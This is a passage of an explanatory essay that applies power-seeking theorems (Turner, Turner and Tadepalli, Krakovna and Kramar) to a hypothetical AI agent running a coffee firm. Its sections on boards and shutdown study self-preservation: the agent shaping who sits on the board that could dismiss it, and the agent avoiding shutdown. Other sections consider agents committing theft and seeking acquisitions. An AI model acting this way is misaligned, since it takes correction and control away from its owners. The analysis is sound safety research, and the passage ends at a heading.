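Suppose the coffee firm has a rival in its building that also pays $8 a sack, and that each sack sells for $20 minus $1 for every sack the two firms order. If each firm orders 4 sacks, each makes $16 in profit, and neither could earn more by changing only its own order. Our agent could instead sign a binding order for 6 sacks before the rival decides.

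| Orders | Selling price | Agent's profit | Agent's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each | $12 | $16 | $48 |
| Agent 6, rival stays at 4 | $10 | $12 | $60 |
| Agent 6, rival cuts to 3 | $11 | $18 | $66 |
| Agent 6, rival matches it | $8 | $0 | $48 |

Once the agent has committed to its order, the rival's most profitable reply is to buy 3 sacks. A profit maximizer that expects this reply buys 50% more sacks than it would if the rival never changed its order. This is how a market leader behaves in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model. If the rival always matched the agent's order, the same purchase would leave the agent with no profit. A revenue maximizer doesn't need to predict the rival's reply, because the larger order doesn't lower its revenue in any of these cases.

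Several agents can also compete for POWER itself. In a project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos defined a player's POWER as the best expected reward it could get against the strategies the others are actually using, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(i, σ) = E[maxₐ f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get if the other players kept their strategies. This is never less than the expected reward it does get, so the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c only if no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

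Suppose two agents each run a coffee firm and are rewarded on users. If each of the 30 coffee drinkers in an office joins exactly one firm, the agents are playing a constant-sum game. Say that equal prices give each firm 15 users, and that a firm that undercuts the other gets 24. If both charge the high price, either could reach 24 by undercutting, so their POWER adds up to 48. If both charge the low price, neither can get more than 15, so the total is 30. If one firm then takes the only kiosk in the lobby and settles at 20 users, the other settles at 10, and the first agent gains exactly the POWER that the second loses.

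Profit works differently. Suppose each user brings $4 of profit at the high price and $1 at the low price. If both firms charge the high price, each makes $60. Undercutting would earn only $24, so neither agent undercuts. If both charge the low price, the most either could make is also $24, by raising its price and keeping 6 users. Both firms therefore have more POWER when prices are high, while their customers pay more.

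*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a later post from the same line of work, reports a partial result for games in which all players receive the same payoff. In these games, POWER is not scarce in the way it is in constant-sum games. The post's more general hypothesis is that scarcity depends on how far the players' goals conflict.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested the cases in between. They put two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned its best policy for each of many goals, as if it were alone. The AI agent then learned its best policies against those fixed human policies. They calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions good for one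 agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both now did better by staying apart, but it made the conflict worse between far-sighted ones. The AI agent's POWER was highest where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Trapping became valuable fairly abruptly, somewhere above a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

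This gives some support to the second half of Turner and colleagues' conjecture, that a patient agent's gains leave others worse off. But the human agent could not adapt, so the result applies better to a pricing program facing customers with settled habits than to two firms with equally good software. The two agents' goals were also unrelated, whereas a firm and its supplier both gain when the firm sells more. In an earlier test on a nine-cell grid, the conflict over POWER disappeared once the correlation between the two agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

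### Resources that cost money to keep

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources only widen an agent's choices, so they are "never detrimental". That is true in their model, where keeping unused resources has no downside.

Suppose someone offers the firm a machine that brings in $25 a year and costs $30 a year to maintain. If the agent can scrap the machine for free, accepting it does no harm. If the offer comes with a service contract the firm can't cancel, the machine loses $5 a year, so a profit maximizer turns it down, but a revenue maximizer with enough cash accepts it.

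Prices may also rise as a firm buys more. If the coffee supplier charges 5 + k/2 dollars a sack for an order of k sacks, an order of 6 costs $8 a sack. The profit maximizer bought 6 sacks when the price was a flat $8, but now it buys 5. The sixth would add $9 to revenue and $10.50 to the bill, because ordering it raises the price of the other five. A bulk discount has the opposite effect. If the supplier charged $8 a sack for small orders and $6 a sack for orders of 7 or more, the profit maximizer would buy 7 and make $49 instead of $36.

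Adjustment costs are the costs of changing size, such as training new staff or closing a shop during building work. They often grow faster than the change itself. For example, suppose a machine costs $100 and brings in $25 a year, starting the year after purchase, for as long as the firm exists. At γ = 0.9 that income is worth $225, so without other costs a profit maximizer would buy as many machines as it could pay for. If installing x machines in one year also costs 12.5x² dollars, the fifth machine adds $212.50 to the total cost and the sixth adds $237.50, so the agent buys five that year.

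The agent buys five machines again the next year and every year after that. These adjustment costs limit how fast the business grows, as in the view Williamson described, but not its final size. The final size is limited only if the return on extra machines falls. A more patient agent also grows faster. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the takings are worth $475 and the agent installs 15 machines a year.

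All these costs give a profit maximizer less reason to acquire resources, but they restrain a revenue or user maximizer only when cash runs short or trade is interrupted.

### Property, contracts and competition law

Theft is a cheap lunch in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' sense only if the agent gets back all the resources it put in. If a court orders the agent to return the goods and pay damages, it ends up with less than it started with. Theorem 2 then gives no reason to expect theft, though it may still apply if the same region offers some lawful gain.

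Whether a legal penalty deters an agent depends on what the agent's score includes.

| Legal consequence | Profit | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or damages | Falls | Falls only if cash runs short | Falls only if cash runs short |
| Refunds to customers | Falls | Falls | Unchanged if they keep their accounts |
| Order to stop trading | Falls | Falls | Active users fall, registered accounts may not |

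Suppose the coffee firm could sell stolen beans for $120, with a 30% chance of having to pay $500. An agent rewarded on profit expects to lose $30 and doesn't sell the beans. An agent rewarded on revenue counts the $120 and ignores the $500, unless paying it would stop later sales. The owner could correct this by subtracting penalties from the reward.

Limited liability, which protects owners from a company's debts, weakens the deterrent even when the agent is rewarded on profit. If the firm has only $100 and can't lose more than it owns, the theft brings $120 with probability 0.7 and costs $100 with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of $54. A firm with valuable future business would have more to lose from bankruptcy.

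US law on predatory pricing also assumes that sellers seek profit. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court required a rival complaining of predatory pricing to show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later through higher prices. A profit maximizer would rarely accept the losses without such a prospect. The coffee firm's user maximizer sells at $3 below cost with no plan to recover anything, so it could drive out a rival and still win in an American court. European Union law doesn't require proof that the seller could recover its losses.

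A revenue maximizer also gains from buying almost any business it can afford, even at twice what the business is worth, because a company normally adds the sales of a firm it controls to its own revenue. In the US, the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. This can stop the agent from buying a competitor, but it may still buy businesses in unrelated industries.

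Law also makes some acquisition easier. A firm can own a warehouse in another city without guarding it by force because courts enforce property rights, and it can borrow against future sales because they enforce contracts. An agent that takes legal penalties into account has less reason to seize things, but legal protection lets it buy and hold far more than it could defend by itself.

### Markets that the agent can't fully see

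Turner and colleagues' theorems cover environments that have finitely many states and where the agent always knows the current state. An agent running a coffee shop doesn't know its rivals' plans or how many passers-by want coffee. A modeller can replace the hidden state with the agent's beliefs about it, but beliefs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many and the finite theorems no longer apply. Theorem 6.13 also requires exact copies, and irregular randomness, such as the strikes that affected only the open forms of the firm, makes them inexact.

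Losing those copies matters for predicting an agent with an unknown goal, but it doesn't change the calculations a revenue maximizer has to make. Uncertainty does change those calculations.

Suppose the firm can open a second site that it can't resell. After all costs, the site will add $60 to profit if local demand is strong and subtract $50 if demand is weak, and both are equally likely. Opening the site is worth $5 on average, so a profit-maximizing agent that can't learn more opens it. If a survey could reveal demand first, the agent would open the site only if demand was strong, which is worth $30 on average, so it would pay up to $25 for the survey. If demand will become clear in a year without a survey, waiting is worth 0.9 × 30 = $27 at γ = 0.9, so the agent keeps its cash until then.

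Turner and colleagues' results favour actions that keep more options open, which in this case means not acquiring the site, since the purchase is irreversible. But an agent rewarded on revenue would open the site at once if it could afford to, because the site brings in some sales whether demand is strong or weak.

An option is also of little use to an agent that can't find it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare a position with two easy-to-reach endings and a position with three endings, two of which each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If each ending's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything can expect 2/3 from the first position and 3/4 from the second. An agent that knows only the easy endings can expect 1/2 from the second. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER that uses the best policies the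 agent knows. By that measure, a firm with three possible export markets gains little from two of them until it learns how to enter them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximization in a realistic world would require near-omniscience. They suggest that an agent with limited reasoning might have other instrumental goals, including computing power and information. Ignorance can therefore give an agent less reason to buy machines and more reason to buy data.

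### Boards, lenders and regulators

Both theories assume that the agent's goal stays fixed. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results on shutdown that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat the agent as separate from its environment. They can model its "death" by removing all its useful actions, but they call such workarounds ad hoc.

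A company's agent has people above it. A board can replace it, a bank can call in a loan, and a regulator can withdraw a licence. A bank that requires a minimum profit restrains a revenue maximizer just as an owner who requires one does.

Without a formal minimum, the agent has to weigh the risk of dismissal. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent buys 10 sacks each period, revenue is $100, but there is a 3% chance at the end of each period that the board will replace it with a profit maximizer. If it buys 8 sacks, revenue is $96 and the board keeps it. The better choice depends on whether the agent's score still counts the firm's revenue after the agent is replaced.

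| What the score counts | 10 sacks, at risk | 8 sacks, safe |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue until dismissal | 787 | 960 |
| The firm's revenue whoever runs it | 966 | 960 |

An agent whose score stops at dismissal buys 8 sacks to please the board. An agent whose score continues after dismissal buys 10 and risks being dismissed, because its replacement would still bring in $84 a period. Either agent would do better if it could buy 10 sacks with no chance of dismissal, which is worth $1,000 in discounted revenue. The first would give up to $40 of that revenue for the security, and the second up to $34. They could get it by winning the board's trust or by gaining influence over who sits on it.

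A profit maximizer has the same goal as a board that wants only profit. It already does what the board would ask, so it would gain nothing from influence over the board unless the board made mistakes or was considering a different goal. Outside control limits how a revenue maximizer uses inputs, which also gives that agent a reason to seek influence over the board.

### Managers with cash to spare

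Companies provide some evidence on how these limits work. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Owners who want profit should receive this money, but Jensen argued that managers have reasons to keep it, similar to those Baumol gave for their interest in sales.

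Suppose a firm has $100 to spare, and the best project it could spend the money on is worth $70. The owners would be $30 better off if the firm paid the money out to them, but starting the project would leave the manager with a larger firm.

Jensen's main example was the American oil industry of the late 1970s and early 1980s. High oil prices had given the companies a lot of cash, while demand was falling and the industry had too much capacity. Managers kept spending heavily on exploration, even though average returns were below the cost of capital. They also bought businesses in other industries, including retailing and office equipment. Jensen cited McConnell and Muscarella, who found that oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration.

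He thought debt could help. A manager who promises a higher dividend can cut it later, but lenders who don't receive their interest can take the company to bankruptcy court. Borrowing and paying the proceeds to shareholders therefore commits the company to paying out future cash. Takeovers were another check, because a buyer could acquire a wasteful company and stop the spending.

This evidence is about people whose private rewards differ from profit, not about profit maximizers. It fits the calculation that an agent rewarded for size will acquire more than one rewarded for profit. It also suggests that this difference appears when the firm has plenty of cash and outsiders have little control. Rosen's pay figures are evidence against assuming that all managers behave this way, because they indicate that pay gave managers less reason to sacrifice profit for sales.

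### Cash returned to shareholders

Companies do return large sums to shareholders. Firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, spent a record $1.020 trillion buying back their shares in the year to September 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion*, 2025). That was up 11.1% from a year earlier, despite a 1% tax on net buybacks that cost the companies about 0.4% of their operating earnings. Worldwide, buybacks reached $572 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the asset manager Janus Henderson (Investment Week, *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials*, 2026). American companies also paid $186.8 billion in dividends that quarter (Randall, *US dividend growth hits 8.7% in Q2 as AI cash flows surge*, 2026).

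These payments are evidence against the idea that profit-seeking firms keep everything they can get. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that already holds enough capital would be expected to make them. An agent rewarded on the firm's closing cash balance would not have made any of them.

But a payout doesn't prove that a firm maximizes profit. Managers may buy back shares because this raises earnings per share, which can increase their bonuses, or shareholders may have forced the payment. Gross payout figures also don't show that companies as a group are giving up resources. EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026) reports that US companies issued more equity than they retired in the second quarter of 2026.

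*Equity Buybacks* (2026), by the investment firm Neuberger, found that the companies spending most on AI equipment were cutting their buybacks, while the companies receiving that spending and financial firms were increasing theirs. This is roughly what we would expect from firms seeking profit, since those that expect a high return from new equipment would keep their cash for it and those with fewer such opportunities would return it to shareholders. But we would see the same pattern if managers at the spending firms simply wanted to build, and we can only tell the two explanations apart by the eventual returns.

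### Regulation that rewards owning more

A change of rules can make the same profit objective lead to more capital. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed this in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). They modeled a monopoly, such as a telephone company, whose regulator limits its return on capital. Let K be the firm's capital, r the yearly cost of each dollar of it and s the highest return the regulator permits. If s is above r and the limit binds, the firm's profit after paying for capital is

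(s − r)K.

The firm can then raise its profit by owning more capital, as long as customers will pay enough for it to earn the permitted return. Averch and Johnson proved that such a firm uses more capital relative to labour than the cheapest way of producing its output requires.

A hypothetical utility can serve its customers with either a $100 million plant and $20 million of labour a year, or a $200 million plant and $16 million of labour a year. Capital costs 6% a year, the regulator permits a return of 10%, and customers would pay up to $40 million a year. The amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

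| | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost, including capital | 26 | 28 |
| Profit without regulation | 14 | 12 |
| Highest revenue under regulation | 30 | 36 |
| Profit under regulation | 4 | 8 |

Regulation leads a profit maximizer to build the larger plant instead of the smaller one, and to make less profit than it would without regulation. It therefore uses more inputs but accumulates less wealth. If the regulator set the permitted return at exactly 6%, profit would be zero with either plant, and the firm would have no reason to prefer one.

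The regulator's goodwill is valuable to this firm. Raising the permitted return from 10% to 11% on the larger plant would add $2 million a year to profit, so the firm would pay up to that much each year for the increase. The regulator can also refuse to count wasteful investment. In early tests on American electric utilities, Spann (1974) found evidence for the effect, but Boyes (1976) did not.

### From companies to AI agents

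Nobody observes a company's reward function, so economists infer it from the company's behaviour. This makes it hard to tell whether an unusually large investment reflects a preference for size, a mistaken forecast or a profitable opportunity. The data also include only companies that survived, so a firm that spent everything on machines and failed in its second year is missing from this year's buyback figures.

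People who run companies want things besides profit and sales. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A manager who orders a crime needs employees to carry it out, and any of them may refuse or tell the police. Managers can also go to prison. An agent scored on revenue has none of these reasons to hold back unless its training supplied them or its owner put them into the score.

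In other respects, an AI agent could face tighter limits than a manager. The owner can record everything it does, limit its spending to $50 a day and replace it overnight without severance pay. Unlike a manager, the agent also can't spend a bonus on personal purchases.

Evidence from companies about the effects of rules probably applies to AI agents better than evidence about motives. If an agent is rewarded on profit and runs a utility whose return on capital is capped at 10%, it has the same reason as human managers to prefer the larger plant. Lenders can also restrain an AI agent, as Jensen describes them restraining managers, provided it borrows through a company they can sue and can't move the cash out of their reach.

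## From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe policies that collect as much reward as possible. Training an agent on revenue may not produce such a policy, and even an agent that earns the highest possible revenue throughout training may have learned some other goal. The agent's owner knows exactly what the reward is but still has to infer what the agent learned from it.

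### What a reward does in training

Many systems learn from rewards by a policy-gradient method. The agent is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After each action, the training program changes the network's weights w by

Δw = η(R − b) ∇log π(a)

Here a is the action the agent took, π(a) is the probability the agent gave that action, R is the reward, b is a typical reward and η is a small step size. The last term, ∇log π(a), is the direction of change to the policy that makes a more likely.

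In the coffee firm, an order of 8 sacks brings in $96 and an order of 6 brings in $84. If b is 90, then R − b is 6 for the larger order and −6 for the smaller one, so the update makes the larger order more likely and the smaller one less likely. The reward determines only the size of each update and whether it makes what the agent just did more or less likely.

The reward for an order can't affect training if the agent never tries that order. If the network assigns a probability of one in a million to ordering 10 sacks, there is a 99% chance that the agent never does so in 10,000 attempts. It is then never trained on the $100 that the order would bring in, even though ordering 10 sacks is the optimal policy.

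An agent that explores well enough to find an optimal policy in training may still not maximize revenue afterwards. Say the supplier sells at most 8 sacks a month during training, and the agent learns to order 8 every time. No policy could have earned more revenue. But several goals would produce the same orders, and they would lead to different orders when the supplier later raises the limit to 17.

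| What the agent may have learned | Order in training | Order with the new limit | Revenue with the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize revenue | 8 | 10 | $100 |
| Always order 8 sacks | 8 | 8 | $96 |
| Maximize users | 8 | 15 to 17 | $51 to $75 |
| Order as much as the supplier allows | 8 | 17 | $51 |

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward changes how a network behaves in new situations but doesn't ensure that the network will keep pursuing reward there. Thorstad similarly distinguishes external optimization, such as rewarding a system for the time users spend on a website, from internal optimization, which is whatever the system learns to optimize in order to do well.

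A trained agent can acquire less or more than the optimal policy would. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, because it had come to treat keys as an end rather than a means. An agent that orders as many sacks of coffee as it can has made the same mistake. It would acquire more than a revenue maximizer, and instrumental convergence wouldn't explain why, since the last seven sacks reduce revenue.

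### Turner's reassessment

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) once predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The thesis also describes another route to the same outcome, in which researchers reward agents for completing tasks and the agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these things helped with the tasks.

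Another researcher had already told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. The critic argued that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy is impossibly complex and resembles a cheat sheet more than skill at a task. The critic also said that under almost any reward, networks might learn to follow rules instead of planning. Turner answered that a simple model is a sensible place to start, and that if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a highly intelligent agent can see it too. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that failing to listen was a serious error that greatly reduced his work's impact.

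Turner hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, and he still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan using internal preferences over outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. But in a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he tells readers to understand his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* before reading the post. The 2021 paper now also carries his disclaimers about treating reward as the agent's goal.

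The coffee firm's revenue maximizer is the kind of agent he still has in mind. Its goal is revenue, and it plans well enough to find the order that brings in the most. The calculations hold for any such agent, but they don't show whether training on revenue will produce one.

Turner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and researchers have since attempted this in two papers.

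### Procedures that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. A whole training process can count as one such procedure, with the reward function as its parameter and the trained agent's behaviour as its result.

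Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. A procedure that picks A whatever the parameter is not retargetable. Retargetability requires only that exchanging the rewards exchanges the behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to want reward or even score well on it.

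The main theorem uses n permutations instead of one. They must meet three conditions for every parameter in an orbit that favours A:

1. Each permutation turns the parameter into one that favours B.
2. The new parameter belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. This answers whether more exchanges guarantee a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper left open. For the firm with one closed ending and three open ones, n is 3, which gives the earlier count of 18 to 6.

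Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the result with a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six arrangements, two for each possible utility of being killed by the ghost. The table gives the probability that the player survives under four procedures. The third, Boltzmann choice, picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

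| Procedure | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Arrangements for survival and for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 to 2 |
| Minimize utility | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 to 2 |
| Boltzmann choice | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 | 4 to 2 |
| Satisfice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 to 0, with 4 ties |

The theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 2 to 1 in each row, because there are two fruits and one ghost. Even a player that tries to do as badly as possible therefore tends to survive.

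That breadth is also a weakness for anyone who knows the metric. An agent that maximizes revenue would run the discounter, while one that minimizes revenue would close the firm, since a closed firm brings in 0. Yet 18 of revenue's 24 permutations keep the firm open under either procedure. Because the count is the same for both agents, an owner can't use it to predict whether either one will close the firm.

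### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms. Their conclusion depends on what the reward applies to, and they work through three cases.

In the simplest case, the reward depends only on which of five actions the agent takes first. A procedure that can learn to prefer any of them tends to choose one of the other four over going down the ladder, by at least 4 to 1. This holds even for an algorithm that learns by trial and error, which finds the best action with a probability of at least 92% if it experiments on 10% of 100 trials. But if every action except going down the ladder killed the player, counting actions would imply that the agent tends to die, whereas counting later outcomes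 would imply that it tends to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice than retargetability over outcomes.

Next, they let the reward assign any number to any screen the player might see at step 1,000. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. If 100 screens were possible by staying and 10,000 only by leaving, n would be 10,000/100, or 100.

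People usually write rewards that score a few features instead, so the third case gives each of the four kinds of item a fixed value and adds up the values of the items the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, so the key's value can be swapped with any of three others. The guaranteed ratio falls from 100 in the invented example to 3.

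Even that ratio understates the tendency when every item has a positive value. A player who leaves can finish with both a key and a sword, which are always worth more than a key alone, so leaving is better under every arrangement. This follows from the rules of the game without any counting.

The training algorithm also matters. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so swapping the reward values can't retarget it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that completed the game, can probably be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that different rewards will train different internal goals into an agent. If so, they expect advanced training to produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. They don't claim to have proved that step, and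 they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and are only partly visible to the agent.

### Switching between commercial metrics

Commercial rewards resemble the third case because an owner typically scores a few quantities and can change the weight on each. In the bad market example, every open form of the firm loses money. The owner assigns the weights 10, 1 and 0 to revenue, profit and users in some order, and training is good enough to find the ending with the highest weighted total.

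| Weight on revenue | Weight on profit | Weight on users | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Discounter |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | Discounter |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Closed |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | Closed |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Platform |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Platform |

This training process is retargetable from closing the firm to keeping it open. Moving the large weight from profit to either of the other metrics makes the trained agent keep the firm open, so n is 2. Of the six arrangements of the weights, four lead to staying open and two lead to closing.

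The result took six separate calculations because Turner and Tadepalli's general results don't apply here. They require the open endings to contain rearranged copies of the closed one. A closed firm scores 0 on revenue, profit and users, so every rearrangement of its scores is also three zeros, and none of the open forms has those scores. The items in the game are much more interchangeable, because a player can finish with one sword as easily as with one key. Reshuffling weights can't turn a discounter's high revenue and small loss into a high profit and a small loss of revenue.

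Adding metrics on which a closed firm scores perfectly, such as few complaints and few refunds, can reverse the direction in which the process is retargetable. If the owner rewards one of the five metrics at a time, closing does better on three of them in the bad market and staying open does better on two, so the process is retargetable only from staying open to closing.

Counting metrics gives only a weak guarantee when there are so few of them. If the owner rewards one of d metrics at a time, each orbit has only d members, so the guarantee can't exceed d − 1 to 1. Three metrics give at most 2 to 1. A guarantee of 99% would take 100 metrics, 99 of which favour staying open, and anyone who had checked all 100 would already know whether the one in use does.

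### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the premise that the goal an agent learns can differ from the reward it was trained on. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, which they represent as a reward function, and ask which goals are consistent with what the agent did.

The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's action in each training state was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

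The theorem concerns a new situation in which the agent can shut down or do something else. Shutdown always leads to a terminal state that the agent never saw in training. The alternatives lead to other unseen states, some of them recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative.

The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for a recurrent state many times. For each recurrent state, Krakovna and Kramar calculate an expected discounted visit count,

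V = E[I₁ + γI₂ + γ²I₃ + …]

where Iₜ is 1 if the agent is in that state t periods from now and 0 otherwise. The discount condition is that V must be greater than 1. If n recurrent states meet it, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit within the compatible set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The proof again works by swapping two rewards. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can enter next month and never leave has a V of 10. If a learned goal assigns a reward of 50 to shutdown and 4 to that state, shutdown is worth 50 and the state is worth 4 × 10 = 40. Swapping the rewards makes the state worth 50 × 10 = 500 and shutdown worth 4. Neither reward affected the agent's behaviour in training, so the new goal fits the data as well as the old one.

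### An agent that has never met shutdown

Suppose the coffee firm's agent trains on revenue, with a limit of 8 sacks and no way to close the business. After training, the firm's building closes for good. The agent can either accept the owner's offer to switch it off or move to one of three sites it has never seen, each of which would stay open indefinitely.

| Possible goal | Fits the training data? | Response to the offer |
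|---|---|---|
| Maximize revenue | Yes | Moves |
| Maximize users | Yes | Moves |
| Do what the owner asks | Yes, if the owner always asked for more revenue | Shuts down |
| Maximize revenue, with a very large bonus for shutdown | Yes | Shuts down |
| Maximize profit | No, it would have ordered 6 sacks | Not applicable |

The discount condition depends on how soon each site opens. A site that opens next month has a V above 1 for any positive γ. A site that opens one month after the first needs γ above 0.5, and one that opens ten months after the first needs γ above about 0.835. For three sites with these opening dates, the theorem guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown for half of the goals at γ = 0.4, two-thirds at γ = 0.7 and three-quarters at γ = 0.9.

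Those figures are minimums. If all three sites open next month, γ is 0.9 and each unseen state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for one goal in 4,000. The fraction is this small almost entirely because the reward for shutdown is counted once. If the agent collected that reward every month, as it does in a terminal state in Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown would be optimal for one goal in four. Training without shutdown provides no evidence about which way of counting the reward is right.

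As with the original theorem, the count is unnecessary when the goal is known. An agent that had learned to maximize revenue would move to any site with sales. This theorem adds information only when the owner doubts that the agent learned to maximize revenue.

### Where the shutdown theorem stops applying

Profit can be negative, but the proof assumes that rewards never are. Suppose a learned goal gives a reward of −5 for shutting down and −1 for each month a site stays open. At γ = 0.9, keeping the site open is worth −10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth −1 and keeping the site open is worth −50, so the agent still shuts down and the proof fails. Adding 10 to every reward would make them all positive but change the goal, because the agent would collect the extra 10 only once for shutting down but every month for staying open.

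The theorem also assumes that the agent can't get back to any state it knew in training. That fits a firm that has lost its building, but not the more ordinary case in which an owner decides to close a business that could have carried on. If the agent's only alternative to shutdown is to go on selling coffee as before, there are no unseen recurrent states and n is 0. Whether the agent avoids shutdown then depends entirely on how its learned goal values shutdown compared with continuing to trade.

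The claim that the values a goal assigns to unseen states can be swapped freely is safe if the agent had no way to reach those states during training. But suppose the simulator had a "close" button that the agent could have pressed and never did. The unused button is evidence about the agent's goal. A goal with a huge bonus for closing does not fit the agent's behavior, because an agent with that goal would have pressed the button.

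Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The most doubtful is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Under that assumption, "maximize revenue, with a bonus for one particular unseen site" is as likely as "maximize revenue". If training favours simpler goals, the agent is more likely to have learned to pursue revenue, users or obedience. Pursuing revenue or users would make it avoid shutdown, but obedience would not. Whether it avoids shutdown therefore depends on how likely training is to produce obedience, which n/(n + 1) does not measure.

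Thorstad (2026) argues that learned goals should go wrong less often, and in fewer ways, as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. The agent that hoarded keys was very simple. When he proposed the same strategy to GPT-4o, a language model, it rejected the strategy, saying that the game rewards opening chests. This is good evidence that the model understood the game, but weaker evidence about what such a model would do after long training on a commercial metric, because an agent can describe one rule correctly and act on another.

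Thorstad objects that the original theorem doesn't show that agents pursue power, and he applies the same objection to both repairs. He also raises what he calls the wise fool problem, which is that these arguments assume an agent clever enough to disempower humanity but model it as a simple learner with little grasp of the reasons not to. This second objection has less force for the coffee firm, where the agent only has to decline an offer and rent a room.

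Other recent theory doesn't show which preferences training on a revenue metric would instil in an agent. Tarsney's 2025 theorems and Gallow's results about random desires don't assume that an agent wants its training reward, but both assume that it already has preferences over outcomes and acts on them.

Designers can also change the situation that Krakovna and Kramar describe, in which training never included shutdown. Thorstad asks of any such threat whether a simple technical fix would remove it. An obvious candidate here is to add shutdown requests to training and reward the agent for complying. The goal of maximizing revenue alone would then no longer fit the training data. "Maximize revenue, except when the owner asks you to stop" would fit, but so would "maximize revenue, except when a request looks like the ones in training." These goals differ only when the owner makes a kind of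 request the agent has never seen.

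## What AI agents given commercial goals have done

Theory doesn't settle what an agent will do after a developer trains it on a commercial metric or tells it to pursue one. In most experiments with commercial goals, researchers prompt a general-purpose language model to make money. This tests how the model carries out an instruction, but not how rewarding it for sales would change it. To test the effect of rewards, researchers have to update the model's weights based on its commercial results, as Bansal and colleagues did with profit.

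### A year with one vending machine

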